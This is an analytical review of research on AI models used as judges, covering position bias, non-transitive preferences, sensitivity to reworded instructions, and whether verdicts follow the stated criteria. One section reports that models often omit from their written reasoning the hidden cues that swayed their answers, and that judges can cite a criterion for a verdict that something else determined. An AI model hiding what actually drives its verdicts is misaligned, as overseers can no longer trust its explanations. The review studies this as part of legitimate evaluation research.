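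RewardBench offers a check because chance agreement there should be about one half, since its labels contain no ties and the correct answer is equally likely to be in either slot. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of the labels, which implies a kappa of 0.886, compared with the reported 0.879. The same calculation comes within about 0.04 of the reported kappa for all 21 judges. On MT-Bench, it differs from the reported kappa by 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.6.

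Chance agreement between two raters with the same label proportions is lowest when the labels are balanced. Norman and colleagues argue instead that balanced labels raise chance agreement, which would explain why the gap is widest on MT-Bench if it were true.

The low kappas therefore mostly show that judges and people disagree about which pairs are too close to call. They don't show that the judges are poor at choosing the better answer when people see a difference. The disagreement matters if the judge has to detect equal quality, but much less if it only has to choose between clearly different candidates. Norman and colleagues' advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still good, provided that figure covers the same pairs as the raw one.

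### Preferences that go in circles

A judge can pass every swap test and still be inconsistent across three candidates. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If it prefers C to A instead, it has produced a cycle, and no ranking of the three can match all its verdicts. Cycles also cost money, because a tester who can't infer A over C from the other two verdicts has to pay for that comparison too.

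To count cycles, the tester checks the three pairwise verdicts for every set of three candidates. Without ties, there are eight possible combinations of verdicts and two are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. With ties, there are 27 combinations. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, count 14 of these as violations, including those in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

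They tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each comparison, they recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each answer, twice in each order, and averaged the results. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, then repeated the count without this tie range. The table gives the share of instructions with a violation.

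| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.3% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One ahead, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| Two close, one behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that violations of transitivity become more common as the candidates get closer in quality, and that the weaker judge is much less transitive. The first conclusion holds for GPT-4-Turbo with either count. Each row covers only one set of models, but a heat map over all 20 models shows the same pattern. The second conclusion depends almost entirely on the ties.

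Some of the violations involving ties aren't contradictions. A perfectly coherent judge might give A a 52% chance of beating B and B a 52% chance of beating C. On the standard model of such preferences, A should then have a 54% chance of beating C. The first two probabilities fall within the tie zone and the third doesn't, so A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which counts as a violation. The columns without ties are therefore the better estimate of how often preferences are really circular, and their rates stay below 3%.

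GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of non-transitivity there does not show that it judges well, however, because a judge that ranks answers by length is perfectly transitive. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons changed with the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that, once averaging had removed this position bias, other fixed preferences, such as one for length, decided the outcome.

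Order also seems to cause most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. In comparisons of three closely matched models, all three verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped on 217 instructions. Only one of those instructions showed a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge also has an inherent tendency towards circular preferences, because some violations remain when order has no effect. One case in 217 is weak evidence for that, though other prompts produced a few more, up to 10 in 181.

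Published rates of non-transitivity can look much more alarming. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to at least one cycle of preferences, not the share of triples that form a cycle. Suppose a judge's 21 verdicts on seven answers all follow one ranking, except that it prefers the worst answer to the best. All seven answers then belong to a cycle, and the rate is 100%. Yu and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie whenever it flipped with the order of the answers, which links more answers together.

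### What single scores avoid and what they lose

Independent pointwise scores can't form cycles once they are fixed, because numbers have an order. If A scores 8, B scores 7 and C scores 5, A ranks above C. Each item is also scored alone, so there are no positions to swap.

Comparing candidates by their scores can produce a cycle unless each candidate's score stays fixed across comparisons. Suppose a noisy judge scores A as 2, 4 or 9, B as 1, 6 or 8, and C as 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. If the judge scores the candidates afresh for every comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine, even though all three average 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that some ways of comparing score distributions can cycle like this. Comparing the candidates' average scores instead prevents it.

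Using only a judge's most likely score hides small differences between answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and some smaller models score answers from 1 to 9, then compared this usual method with averaging all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 for one answer, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another, both get a 7, although the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. When GPT-4o gave no reasoning first, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the weighted averages were right on 72% of those tied pairs.

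A finer scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, the share of ties in GPT-4o's most likely scores rose to 20%, apparently partly because the model gives multiples of 5 far more often than other scores. Rounding the weighted average to a whole number worked better, and ties fell from 16% to 3%.

Even with weighted averages, GPT-4o did better when it saw both answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 88.0% with single scores and 90.5% with pairwise choices in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B did better with single scores, reaching 79.3%, compared with 76.8% when it scored both answers side by side, the better of the two pairwise methods. Wang and colleagues think pairwise comparison requires a stronger judge. If that's right, a team with a small judge has little reason to accept the position bias that comes with pairs.

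Another option is to show the judge the whole list and ask for a single ranking, which can't contain a cycle. On MT-Bench, with six answers to each question, GPT-4o's direct rankings matched people about as well as its pairwise choices did (86.8% against 87.3% for the best pairwise setting). But direct ranking also had the most position bias of the three list formats Wang and colleagues tried, and six answers have 720 possible orders, so testing every order is impractical.

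### Averaging both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and combine the results. The method of combining them can change the outcome. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. If the tester picks a winner in each order, the result is a tie. If the tester averages the probabilities first, A wins with 65%.

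Wang and colleagues tried both methods with Llama 3.1 8B, counting a tie as half correct. Picking a winner in each order gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, and averaging the probabilities from the two orders first gave 73.1%. A verdict that flips can therefore still contain information, because the judge's preference may be stronger in one order than in the other. GPT-4o gained at most one percentage point from averaging first, since its verdicts flipped less often. If the tester then keeps only the winner, a near-even split looks the same as a strong preference. The tester can avoid this by reporting the averaged probability.

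Averaging also made GPT-4-Turbo's preferences more transitive. Xu and colleagues counted 17% to 44% fewer violations than with a random order for each comparison, and the reduction was smallest for closely matched models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the count rose slightly, because averaging moved many of its preferences close enough to 0.5 to count as ties.

The method requires the judge's probabilities, but Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers they tested don't expose them. A tester can estimate the probabilities by sampling several verdicts in each order, but this costs several times as much. Averaging also removes only effects that are equal and opposite in the two orders, so it doesn't correct a preference for long answers.

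### Allowing ties

There is poor evidence for letting the judge declare a tie when two answers are almost equal. When Xu and colleagues added a tie option for GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning before the verdict, the number of instructions on which all three comparisons gave the same result after the answers were swapped fell from 301 to 210. The effect on transitivity depended on how violations were counted. With the tie zone, they fell from 153 to 144, but without it they rose from 47 to 92.

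Wang and colleagues found that judges were generally most accurate when they had to choose a winner. Allowing ties lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 74.2% to 73.2% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, while GPT-4o's best result on RewardBench hardly changed. It seems better to force a choice in each order and let the tester record a tie when the averaged preference is close to even. The tester can then set the threshold for a tie and use the same one for every judge.

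### Round-robin ranking

Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank the models by how often they win. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place.

They attribute this to non-transitive judgement, but a perfectly consistent judge could cause it too. Say a judge ranks three models A, B, C on the first question, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Each ranking is coherent, yet overall A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two questions out of three. With A as the baseline, C wins two thirds of its comparisons and B only one third, even though B beats C head to head. Some of the instability may therefore come from models having different strengths, and a better judge wouldn't remove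 that part.

In a round-robin tournament, every model meets every other. Xu and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model a strength β and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Each model's strength is a single number, so the final ranking contains no cycles and needs no baseline. It also agreed slightly better with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena than the fixed-baseline ranking did. With answer length corrected for in both, the Kendall correlation, which measures how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, was 86.3% rather than 82.1%, a difference of four of the 190 pairs among 20 models. The length correction had a much larger effect, bringing 18 pairs in the fixed-baseline ranking into agreement with the human ranking.

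Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 match-ups, instead of the 19 needed to compare them all with one baseline model. Xu and colleagues propose a smaller tournament in which each new model meets only opponents of similar estimated strength, about five for a leaderboard of 20. They found that its rankings agreed with people's nearly as well as those of the full tournament. But neither version makes the judge's individual verdicts more coherent. Giving each model a single strength score hides circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so finding them requires comparing the observed results with the fitted ones. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo drew level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72.

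Yu and colleagues tried to make the judge itself more consistent. They removed the verdicts that caused circles, about a fifth of the total, from a training set and trained a small judge on the rest. The share of answers in circles fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points.

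## Rewording the instructions

An AI judge can pass the swap test and still change its verdict when someone rewords its instructions. In the paraphrase test, the tester writes two instructions that ask for the same decision, keeps the items, the order of the candidates and the settings fixed, and counts how often the verdicts match. For example, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) paired "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

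The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same decision under both wordings. Despite the name, a higher score means less sensitivity. The score does not measure whether the decisions are correct.

### Separating wording from noise

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), researchers re-ran a judge, Qwen 3.5, on 300 conversations with a prompt that asked for the evidence and reasoning before the verdict. The judge gave the same verdict in 275 (92%) of the 299 conversations that had a valid result in both runs. Some of the other 24 verdicts might also have changed if the original prompt had been repeated, so this comparison doesn't show how many of the changes the new prompt caused.

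Yagubyan reduced the noise by collecting 20 votes under each of two prompts and comparing the majorities. The majority changed in five of 20 cases (ten questions, each with two judges). Some noise remains. If a judge splits 60 to 40 on a question, two sets of 20 votes under the same prompt will have different majorities about 30% of the time (breaking ties at random). Most of Yagubyan's questions were less evenly split, so the prompt probably explains some of the five changes. But the second prompt also gave the judge step-by-step instructions, which is more than a change of wording.

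Bellibatlu and colleagues instead measure the noise and subtract it. They send each wording twice, which takes four calls per item, and calculate

corrected score = agreement between wordings − repeat agreement

Suppose a judge gives the same decision on 88% of items under two different wordings, and on 96% when it gets the same wording twice. The corrected score is 0.88 − 0.96 = −0.08. Rewording lowers agreement by 8 percentage points, and the remaining 4 points of disagreement are noise.

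The correction understates the effect of wording on noisy judges. Suppose a change of wording reverses the usual verdict of two judges. The first always returns YES under the first wording and NO under the second, so its repeat agreement is 1 and its agreement between wordings is 0, a loss of 1.00. The second judge is noisier and returns YES 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. Two of its runs agree 52% of the time with the same wording and 48% with different ones, a loss of only 0.04.

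In general, if the judge gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected corrected score for an item is

−½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The formula squares the shift in probabilities, so halving the shift cuts the measured loss to a quarter. The result can never be positive, so a value slightly below zero is weak evidence of anything. The size of the loss matters much more than its sign.

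For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues report cases with repeat agreement below 0.90 but decline to interpret them. For example, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its coherence rating on more than a third of summaries when the same prompt was repeated. Its agreement was 0.630 on repeats and 0.628 between wordings, so the corrected loss was 0.002, which could be mistaken for near-perfect stability.

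The same thing happened when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that manages a model's calls and settings. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and didn't let them control the temperature. On the coherence task, agreement between wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The corrected loss therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge became much less consistent. On the other three tasks, the loss shrank by between 50% and 85%.

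Three of the four harness results fall below the 0.90 cut-off. The fourth, for judging facts, has a repeat agreement of 0.910, but its loss still dropped from 0.044 to 0.010, so a result just above the cut-off can also be misleading. Batching may be part of the cause, because a judge that answers fifty items together has other items in its context. A team that plans to run its judge in a harness should run the paraphrase test there as well.

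### Twenty-five judges and four tasks

JudgeSense contains 880 items with existing human labels. The judge decides whether a statement is factually correct (250 items), rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), picks the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19 (250), or picks the better of two answers from MT-Bench (130). Each task has five wordings, and each item comes with two of them. Pairs of candidates appear in both orders.

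The 25 judges came from eight developers and ran on six providers' services, all but one at temperature 0. The table leaves out cases with repeat agreement below 0.90. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, which treat each developer's models as a group.

| Task | Judges counted | Average loss of agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.114 to 0.248 |
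| Factual correctness | 24 | 0.057 | 0.029 to 0.085 |
| Better answer | 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| More relevant passage | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 to 0.058 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. If they treat the 25 judges as independent, the loss is significantly larger than 0.02 on all four tasks. But seven of the judges are Alibaba's Qwen models, which probably share training data and methods, so a quirk they have in common would count seven times. When the researchers group the judges by developer, the averages stay the same but the uncertainty grows, and the loss is no longer significantly larger than 0.02 on the two pairwise tasks, which are choosing the better answer and choosing the more relevant passage. The better-answer result is close to significant, with a p-value of 0.042 before the correction for testing four tasks. The losses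 on both pairwise tasks may well still be larger than 0.02.

The researchers set the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and the 0.90 cut-off after a pilot in which a wrong setting had hidden the whole effect. The cut-off also raises the largest result, the coherence loss, from 0.158 to 0.181, though even the lower figure is far above those for the other tasks.

Individual judges differed a great deal on coherence.

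| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement between wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.298 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.916 | 0.736 | 0.180 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.978 | 0.892 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.062 |

Llama 3.1 8B gave identical ratings when the same request was repeated, but changed a third of them when the request was reworded. Gemini 3.7 Flash has the smallest corrected loss of the judges counted, but Mistral Medium agrees with itself more often between wordings. This raw agreement probably matters more to someone who plans to ask only once, since both noise and wording can change the one verdict they get. The corrected loss is more useful for deciding what to fix.

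Model size didn't predict stability. On the relevance task, Qwen 3 lost 0.032 with 8 billion parameters, 0.004 with 14 billion and 0.036 with 32 billion.

Most of the extra instability on coherence comes from having five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Coherence was still the least stable task, but its loss was only about a third higher than that for factual correctness. A different cutoff would have given a different figure. The low losses on the two-answer tasks are also harder to interpret, because the test records perfect agreement even when a judge moves from a confident YES to a hesitant one.

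The coherence ratings weren't very accurate either. Only six of the 25 judges matched the human rating more than 40% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it 35% of the time. The human ratings are rounded averages of three people's ratings, so we should expect some misses by one point.

The evidence is limited because JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models and most of its judges are small or medium-sized. All the instructions are in English. The data also can't show which wording is best, because different wordings were used with different items.

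### Errors in the first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were hard-coded, although the description said they came from established benchmarks. In the pairwise tasks, the correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered A looked perfect. Most judges got a perfect score for consistency.

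One of the factuality prompts also reversed the meaning of the answers. It asked whether a response contained factual errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO, while for the other prompts it was YES. A judge that answered both kinds of prompt correctly would therefore count as inconsistent. This prompt produced almost the same apparent flip rate for every judge. Real sensitivity ought to vary between models, so a uniform rate suggests a fault in the test.

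The first version used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. That conclusion no longer held with 25 judges. On coherence, the least stable judge lost 0.270 more than the most stable one, a wider gap than the typical judge showed between its best and worst tasks.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new errors. The program rotated through the pairs of wordings while alternating correct and incorrect statements, and the two cycles coincided, so the wording of the request predicted the right answer. Another error gave the same answer text contradictory labels in different comparisons, so a judge that assessed the text consistently was bound to be marked wrong on many of them.

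They found these errors by working out what a program with no understanding could score. On the final version, always picking A scores 50% on both pairwise tasks, and picking the longer candidate scores 48% and 51%. Choosing the passage that shares more words with the query scores 54% on the items where the overlap differs. This kind of check needs no calls to a model and would have caught the always-first error at once.

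### When two prompts ask the same question

A paraphrase test works only if the two wordings mean the same thing. If they don't, a judge that answers both correctly will look unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues used software to check that the wordings in each pair specified the same labels, kept YES and NO the right way round and named the right quality. But no independent reviewer judged whether the 40 pairs were equivalent. There are only 20 wordings, so readers can check them, and they look close in meaning. Still, some people would hesitate to call a statement accurate if it is factually correct but leaves a misleading impression.

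A longer rubric has more places where rewording can change the meaning. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score essays and other texts with an original rubric, a version that listed the levels from lowest to highest, and a paraphrase. Agreement with human scores tended to shift more for methods that rely directly on the rubric's text than for their own method, which first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The differences were smaller on a task with a short, simple rubric.

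Reordering the instructions leaves every sentence intact, so any effect on the scores is a fault in the judge. An effect of paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because paraphrasing can change the meaning. In one example, the top level originally requires an explanation that is "crystal clear and completely logical", while the paraphrase requires "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". Flawless reasoning is arguably a higher standard, and the subject changes from the explanation to the writing. A judge that gave a lower score under the paraphrase might therefore be reading it correctly.

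Sometimes a small edit changes the task. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used models to score several patterns of reasoning in forecasters' explanations. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request instead of all together, 59.6% of its scores stayed the same. Scoring the patterns together lets the model compare them and perhaps balance one score against another, so I hesitate to call this sensitivity to wording.

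*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed the list of valid scores from the judge's prompt, and about 30% of the scores moved by one point. Some of those scores may have changed even if the original prompt had been run again. Removing the list had little effect on whether the judge agreed with people. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 439 of 495 scores either matched the human score under both prompts or differed from it under both.

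Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, took more care to keep the meaning of the instructions the same when rewording them. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. Three people checked each rewrite of the policy on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and the burden of proof. They accepted changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" but rejected "should avoid" because it weakens the rule.

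They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, where the verdict ought to change on some items. Like Chen and colleagues' sensitivity measure, this catches a judge that looks stable only because it ignores changes. (Reversing a criterion outright is a harsher version.)

Four small commercial judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when the policy became lenient, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the policy did affect their verdicts. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for plain repeats. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect for three of the four judges.

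Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to real changes and equivalent rewrites "with comparable strength". Their figures don't support that, since 32% is more than three times 9.1%. The flip rates are also probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately filled half of their main sample with ambiguous cases, which make up only about 10% of the benchmark it came from. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, flipped no more often under equivalent rewrites than under plain repeats. The researchers counted 31% of its flips as unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases, but these may just be noise.

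Even so, 9% is a lot for a safety benchmark that treats the verdicts as the correct answers. If two agents' safety scores differ by a few points and different teams wrote the two policies, the policies' wording could account for the difference.

### Rigid answer matching

Before researchers tested judges this way, they had found that rewording a question could drastically change a model's score on ordinary benchmarks. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this change comes from how software marks the answers. Some software looks for an exact format and rejects correct answers that are phrased differently. Other software ignores what the model would write and compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options.

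In one study, seven models answered the same questions in twelve wordings. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the software compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead judged whether the replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the software could already recognise equivalent expressions, using a model as the judge made almost no difference. Careful marking therefore seems to matter more than whether a model does it.

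The average can stay steady while results on individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the replies, correctness was the same under all twelve wordings for 73% of questions, but for only 52% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues count this as high agreement, although on nearly half of those difficult questions, at least one wording changed whether the model was right.

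Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that Hua and colleagues varied the wording given to the model being tested but kept the judge's instructions fixed. Even if using a judge makes benchmark scores depend less on the prompt's wording, someone still has to measure how much the wording of the judge's instructions affects its judgements, and I think that's right. Hua and colleagues' judge could also see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it, which is easier than judging coherence with no correct answer to compare with.

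JudgeSense also claims that its strict parsing of the judge's answers protects it from the criticism. This defence is weaker, because strict parsing is what Hua and colleagues object to. JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so a judge that breaks the format under one wording would look sensitive even if its opinion hadn't changed. The rates of unreadable answers are a better defence. On coherence, no judge gave unreadable answers more than 0.8% of the time, which is far too little to explain a loss of 0.181. On relevance, the rate reached 9% for one of the judges counted, so formatting could explain part of the much smaller loss there.

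Refusals should be analysed separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the relevance requests, perhaps because the passages were medical, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Rewording the instructions can change whether a judge answers at all, and a tester who drops the refusals will miss this.

### Averaging or fixing the wording

One remedy is to word the instructions in several ways and average the scores. This does more than averaging repeated replies to one prompt, because repetition doesn't reduce the effect of that prompt's wording. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses repetition, averaging eight replies to the same request.

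Suppose that wordings shift a score with variance w and that random noise adds variance e. Then the variance of the average of n scores is

one wording, n repeats: w + e/n

n wordings, one reply each: (w + e)/n

When the standard deviation is 0.5 points for wording and 0.6 for noise, the average score from eight repeats of one wording has a standard deviation of 0.54. Using eight different wordings reduces this to 0.28 with the same number of calls. This comparison assumes the wordings are equally good and their effects are independent. If one model writes all eight, they may share a slant, which would make the gain smaller.

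*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) is the largest trial of reworded instructions, in which six models scored the quality of research with 58 prompts. It calls averaging scores from different prompts a "universally successful strategy", judged by the correlation with a reference standard. Some of that success must come from having 58 scores instead of one. Measuring how much the varied wording contributes would require a comparison with 58 repeats of a single prompt. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt, so a team that can afford extra calls might do better to use some of them on a second model.

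Averaging also doesn't help if the prompts cover different questions. If four wordings are about feasibility and four are about overall promise, the average is an arbitrary mixture of the two. The tester should settle the wordings before looking at any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep the ones that favour the preferred candidate. The tester should also report how far the scores spread between wordings, along with the average.

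The opposite remedy is to keep one wording throughout. Hong and colleagues have a model turn the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which the judge applies unchanged to every text, quoting evidence for its decisions. They then adjust the scores to match 200 examples scored by people. When GPT-4o-mini instead interpreted the original rubric afresh each time, agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, in one case from 0.61 to 0.55. Each drop was less than 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

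Fixing the wording means every candidate gets the same request, but it doesn't show that another reasonable wording would give the same result. Writing the checklist also involves choices. When GPT-4o compiled the rubric for summaries three times, it produced 20 items each time, but the number that called for a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

The better remedy depends on how the scores are used. If a wording lowers every essay's score by half a point, the ranking doesn't change, so a tester who only needs a ranking can use the same wording for every essay. If essays must reach a pass mark, such as 7, losing half a point can make some of them fail, so the tester needs to know how much the scores vary between wordings before setting the mark.

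## Whether verdicts follow the stated criteria

An AI judge may give the same verdict under every wording of a rubric because it makes little use of the rubric. If a funder asks it to score a proposal's feasibility and it scores the prose instead, repeating or rewording the request won't reveal the mistake, because the prose stays the same.

Less extreme departures are probably more common. Judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), so the score for one partly reflects the other. They can also read a criterion differently from people. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge scored how faithfully answers interpreted people's remarks. It marked down some inferences that human raters accepted and gave top marks to some answers that stayed close to the topic but hardly interpreted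 anything. Even the numbering of a rubric's levels can affect verdicts, and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* found no judge fully immune to this.

### Why the judge's explanation isn't enough

Most AI judges can explain their verdicts, but the same model writes both the verdict and the explanation, and it can cite the right criterion for a score that something else determined. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which sets out a framework for detecting such rationalisation in AI judges, describes earlier experiments in which hidden cues influenced models' answers to questions, but the models often left these cues out of their written reasoning. Later reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers.

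There is less evidence about judges themselves. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out that the studies it discusses either didn't evaluate the judges' explanations or only checked qualities such as coherence and stability. A false explanation can be both coherent and stable. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents rubric-grading software that makes the judge explain every verdict, but warns that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and no replacement for human review.

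Explanations are still useful for finding something to test. In the study of interpretations, the judge's explanations often criticized an answer for adding something "not explicitly stated", which suggested that the judge applied a narrow standard of faithfulness. If an explanation says a proposal lost marks for lacking a budget, the tester can add a sensible budget and have the judge score the proposal again several times. If the scores don't change, the missing budget probably wasn't the cause. The tester can also change something the explanation never mentions, such as length, and see whether the scores change.

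### Reversing the criterion

A more direct test is to keep the item fixed, replace the criterion with its opposite and check whether the verdict reverses, regardless of the explanation. For example, an answer that satisfies "recommends seeing a doctor" must violate "does not recommend seeing a doctor".

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. Two small open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the answers, and a third small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The judge was apparently Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also a small open model, which the researchers name in their general set-up but not for this test.

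| The judge's two verdicts | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, as expected | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Violated" both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge is insensitive to changes in the criterion. The table suggests, more specifically, that the judge hardly ever answered "satisfied". A reversal needs one "satisfied" verdict, and the judge gave only 184 of them in 2,000 verdicts on Gemma's answers, so the reversal rate couldn't have exceeded 18.4%.

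The judge's verdicts on the two versions also look unrelated. For Gemma's answers, it returned "violated" 94.9% of the time under one version and 86.7% under the other. Two unrelated verdicts with those frequencies would differ in

0.949 × 0.133 + 0.051 × 0.867 = 17.0%

of cases, and the observed rate was 16.8%. For Llama's answers, the same calculation gives 32.7%, against an observed 32.2%. If the judge had followed the criterion, and each reversed criterion had been a true opposite, its verdict on one version would have determined its verdict on the other.

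The reversed criteria may not have been true opposites. Mistral-7B could have reversed "advises a blood test" into "does not advise a blood test" or into "advises against a blood test". An answer that never mentions blood tests violates both the original and the second reversal, so a judge would be right to return "violated" twice. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but give no error rate, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 824 double "violated" verdicts were mistakes. They also list a temperature of 1 for all model queries and don't report repeating any query unchanged, so some of the inconsistent verdicts may be noise.

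A companion test keeps the criterion and changes the answer, so it doesn't depend on reversing criteria correctly. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge assessed both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25% for each outcome. The judge was right about roughly 60% of individual answers. Some of the answers may also have been faulty, but this result makes it harder to attribute all of the judge's errors to badly reversed criteria.

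Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. They argue that the correct label shouldn't be recoverable from the rubric, but this seems wrong because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, which would make even a perfect judge's verdicts partly predictable. The criteria the judge marked as violated were longer on average, as one would expect if longer criteria demand more.

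A stronger version of the reversal test would have people confirm that exactly one of the two criteria is true of each answer. It would also use a set of items in which about half satisfy the original criterion, so that a judge's habit of answering "violated" would be detectable.

### Planting a violation

A tester can take a sound piece of work, introduce one fault that breaks one criterion, and check whether the judge flags it. The tester must also give the judge the sound version, because a judge that flags everything as a violation would catch every fault.

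*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests the AI judge used in MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Of the benchmark's 129 criteria, fixed rules check 20 and the judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the other 109. For each of these 109, the researchers adapted a correct workbook into a clean example and a faulty one. The task writers planted the faults by hand, aiming for violations that were "unambiguous but not trivially detectable". The judge graded all 218 examples three times. It was right in all three runs on 207 examples (95.0%) and in at least two runs on 217.

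The researchers also had experts grade 12 workbooks that agents had actually produced, and compared the judge's verdicts with theirs.

| | Planted examples | Agents' workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Correct | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Sound work wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The judge missed violations more than three times as often in real work as in the planted test. This is unsurprising, since the planted faults were meant to be clear, whereas an agent might label most of its units and forget a few. A planted test therefore shows close to the judge's best performance. The overall accuracy is also less informative than it looks, because the published error rates imply that only about a fifth of the experts' verdicts were violations, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 80% of the time.

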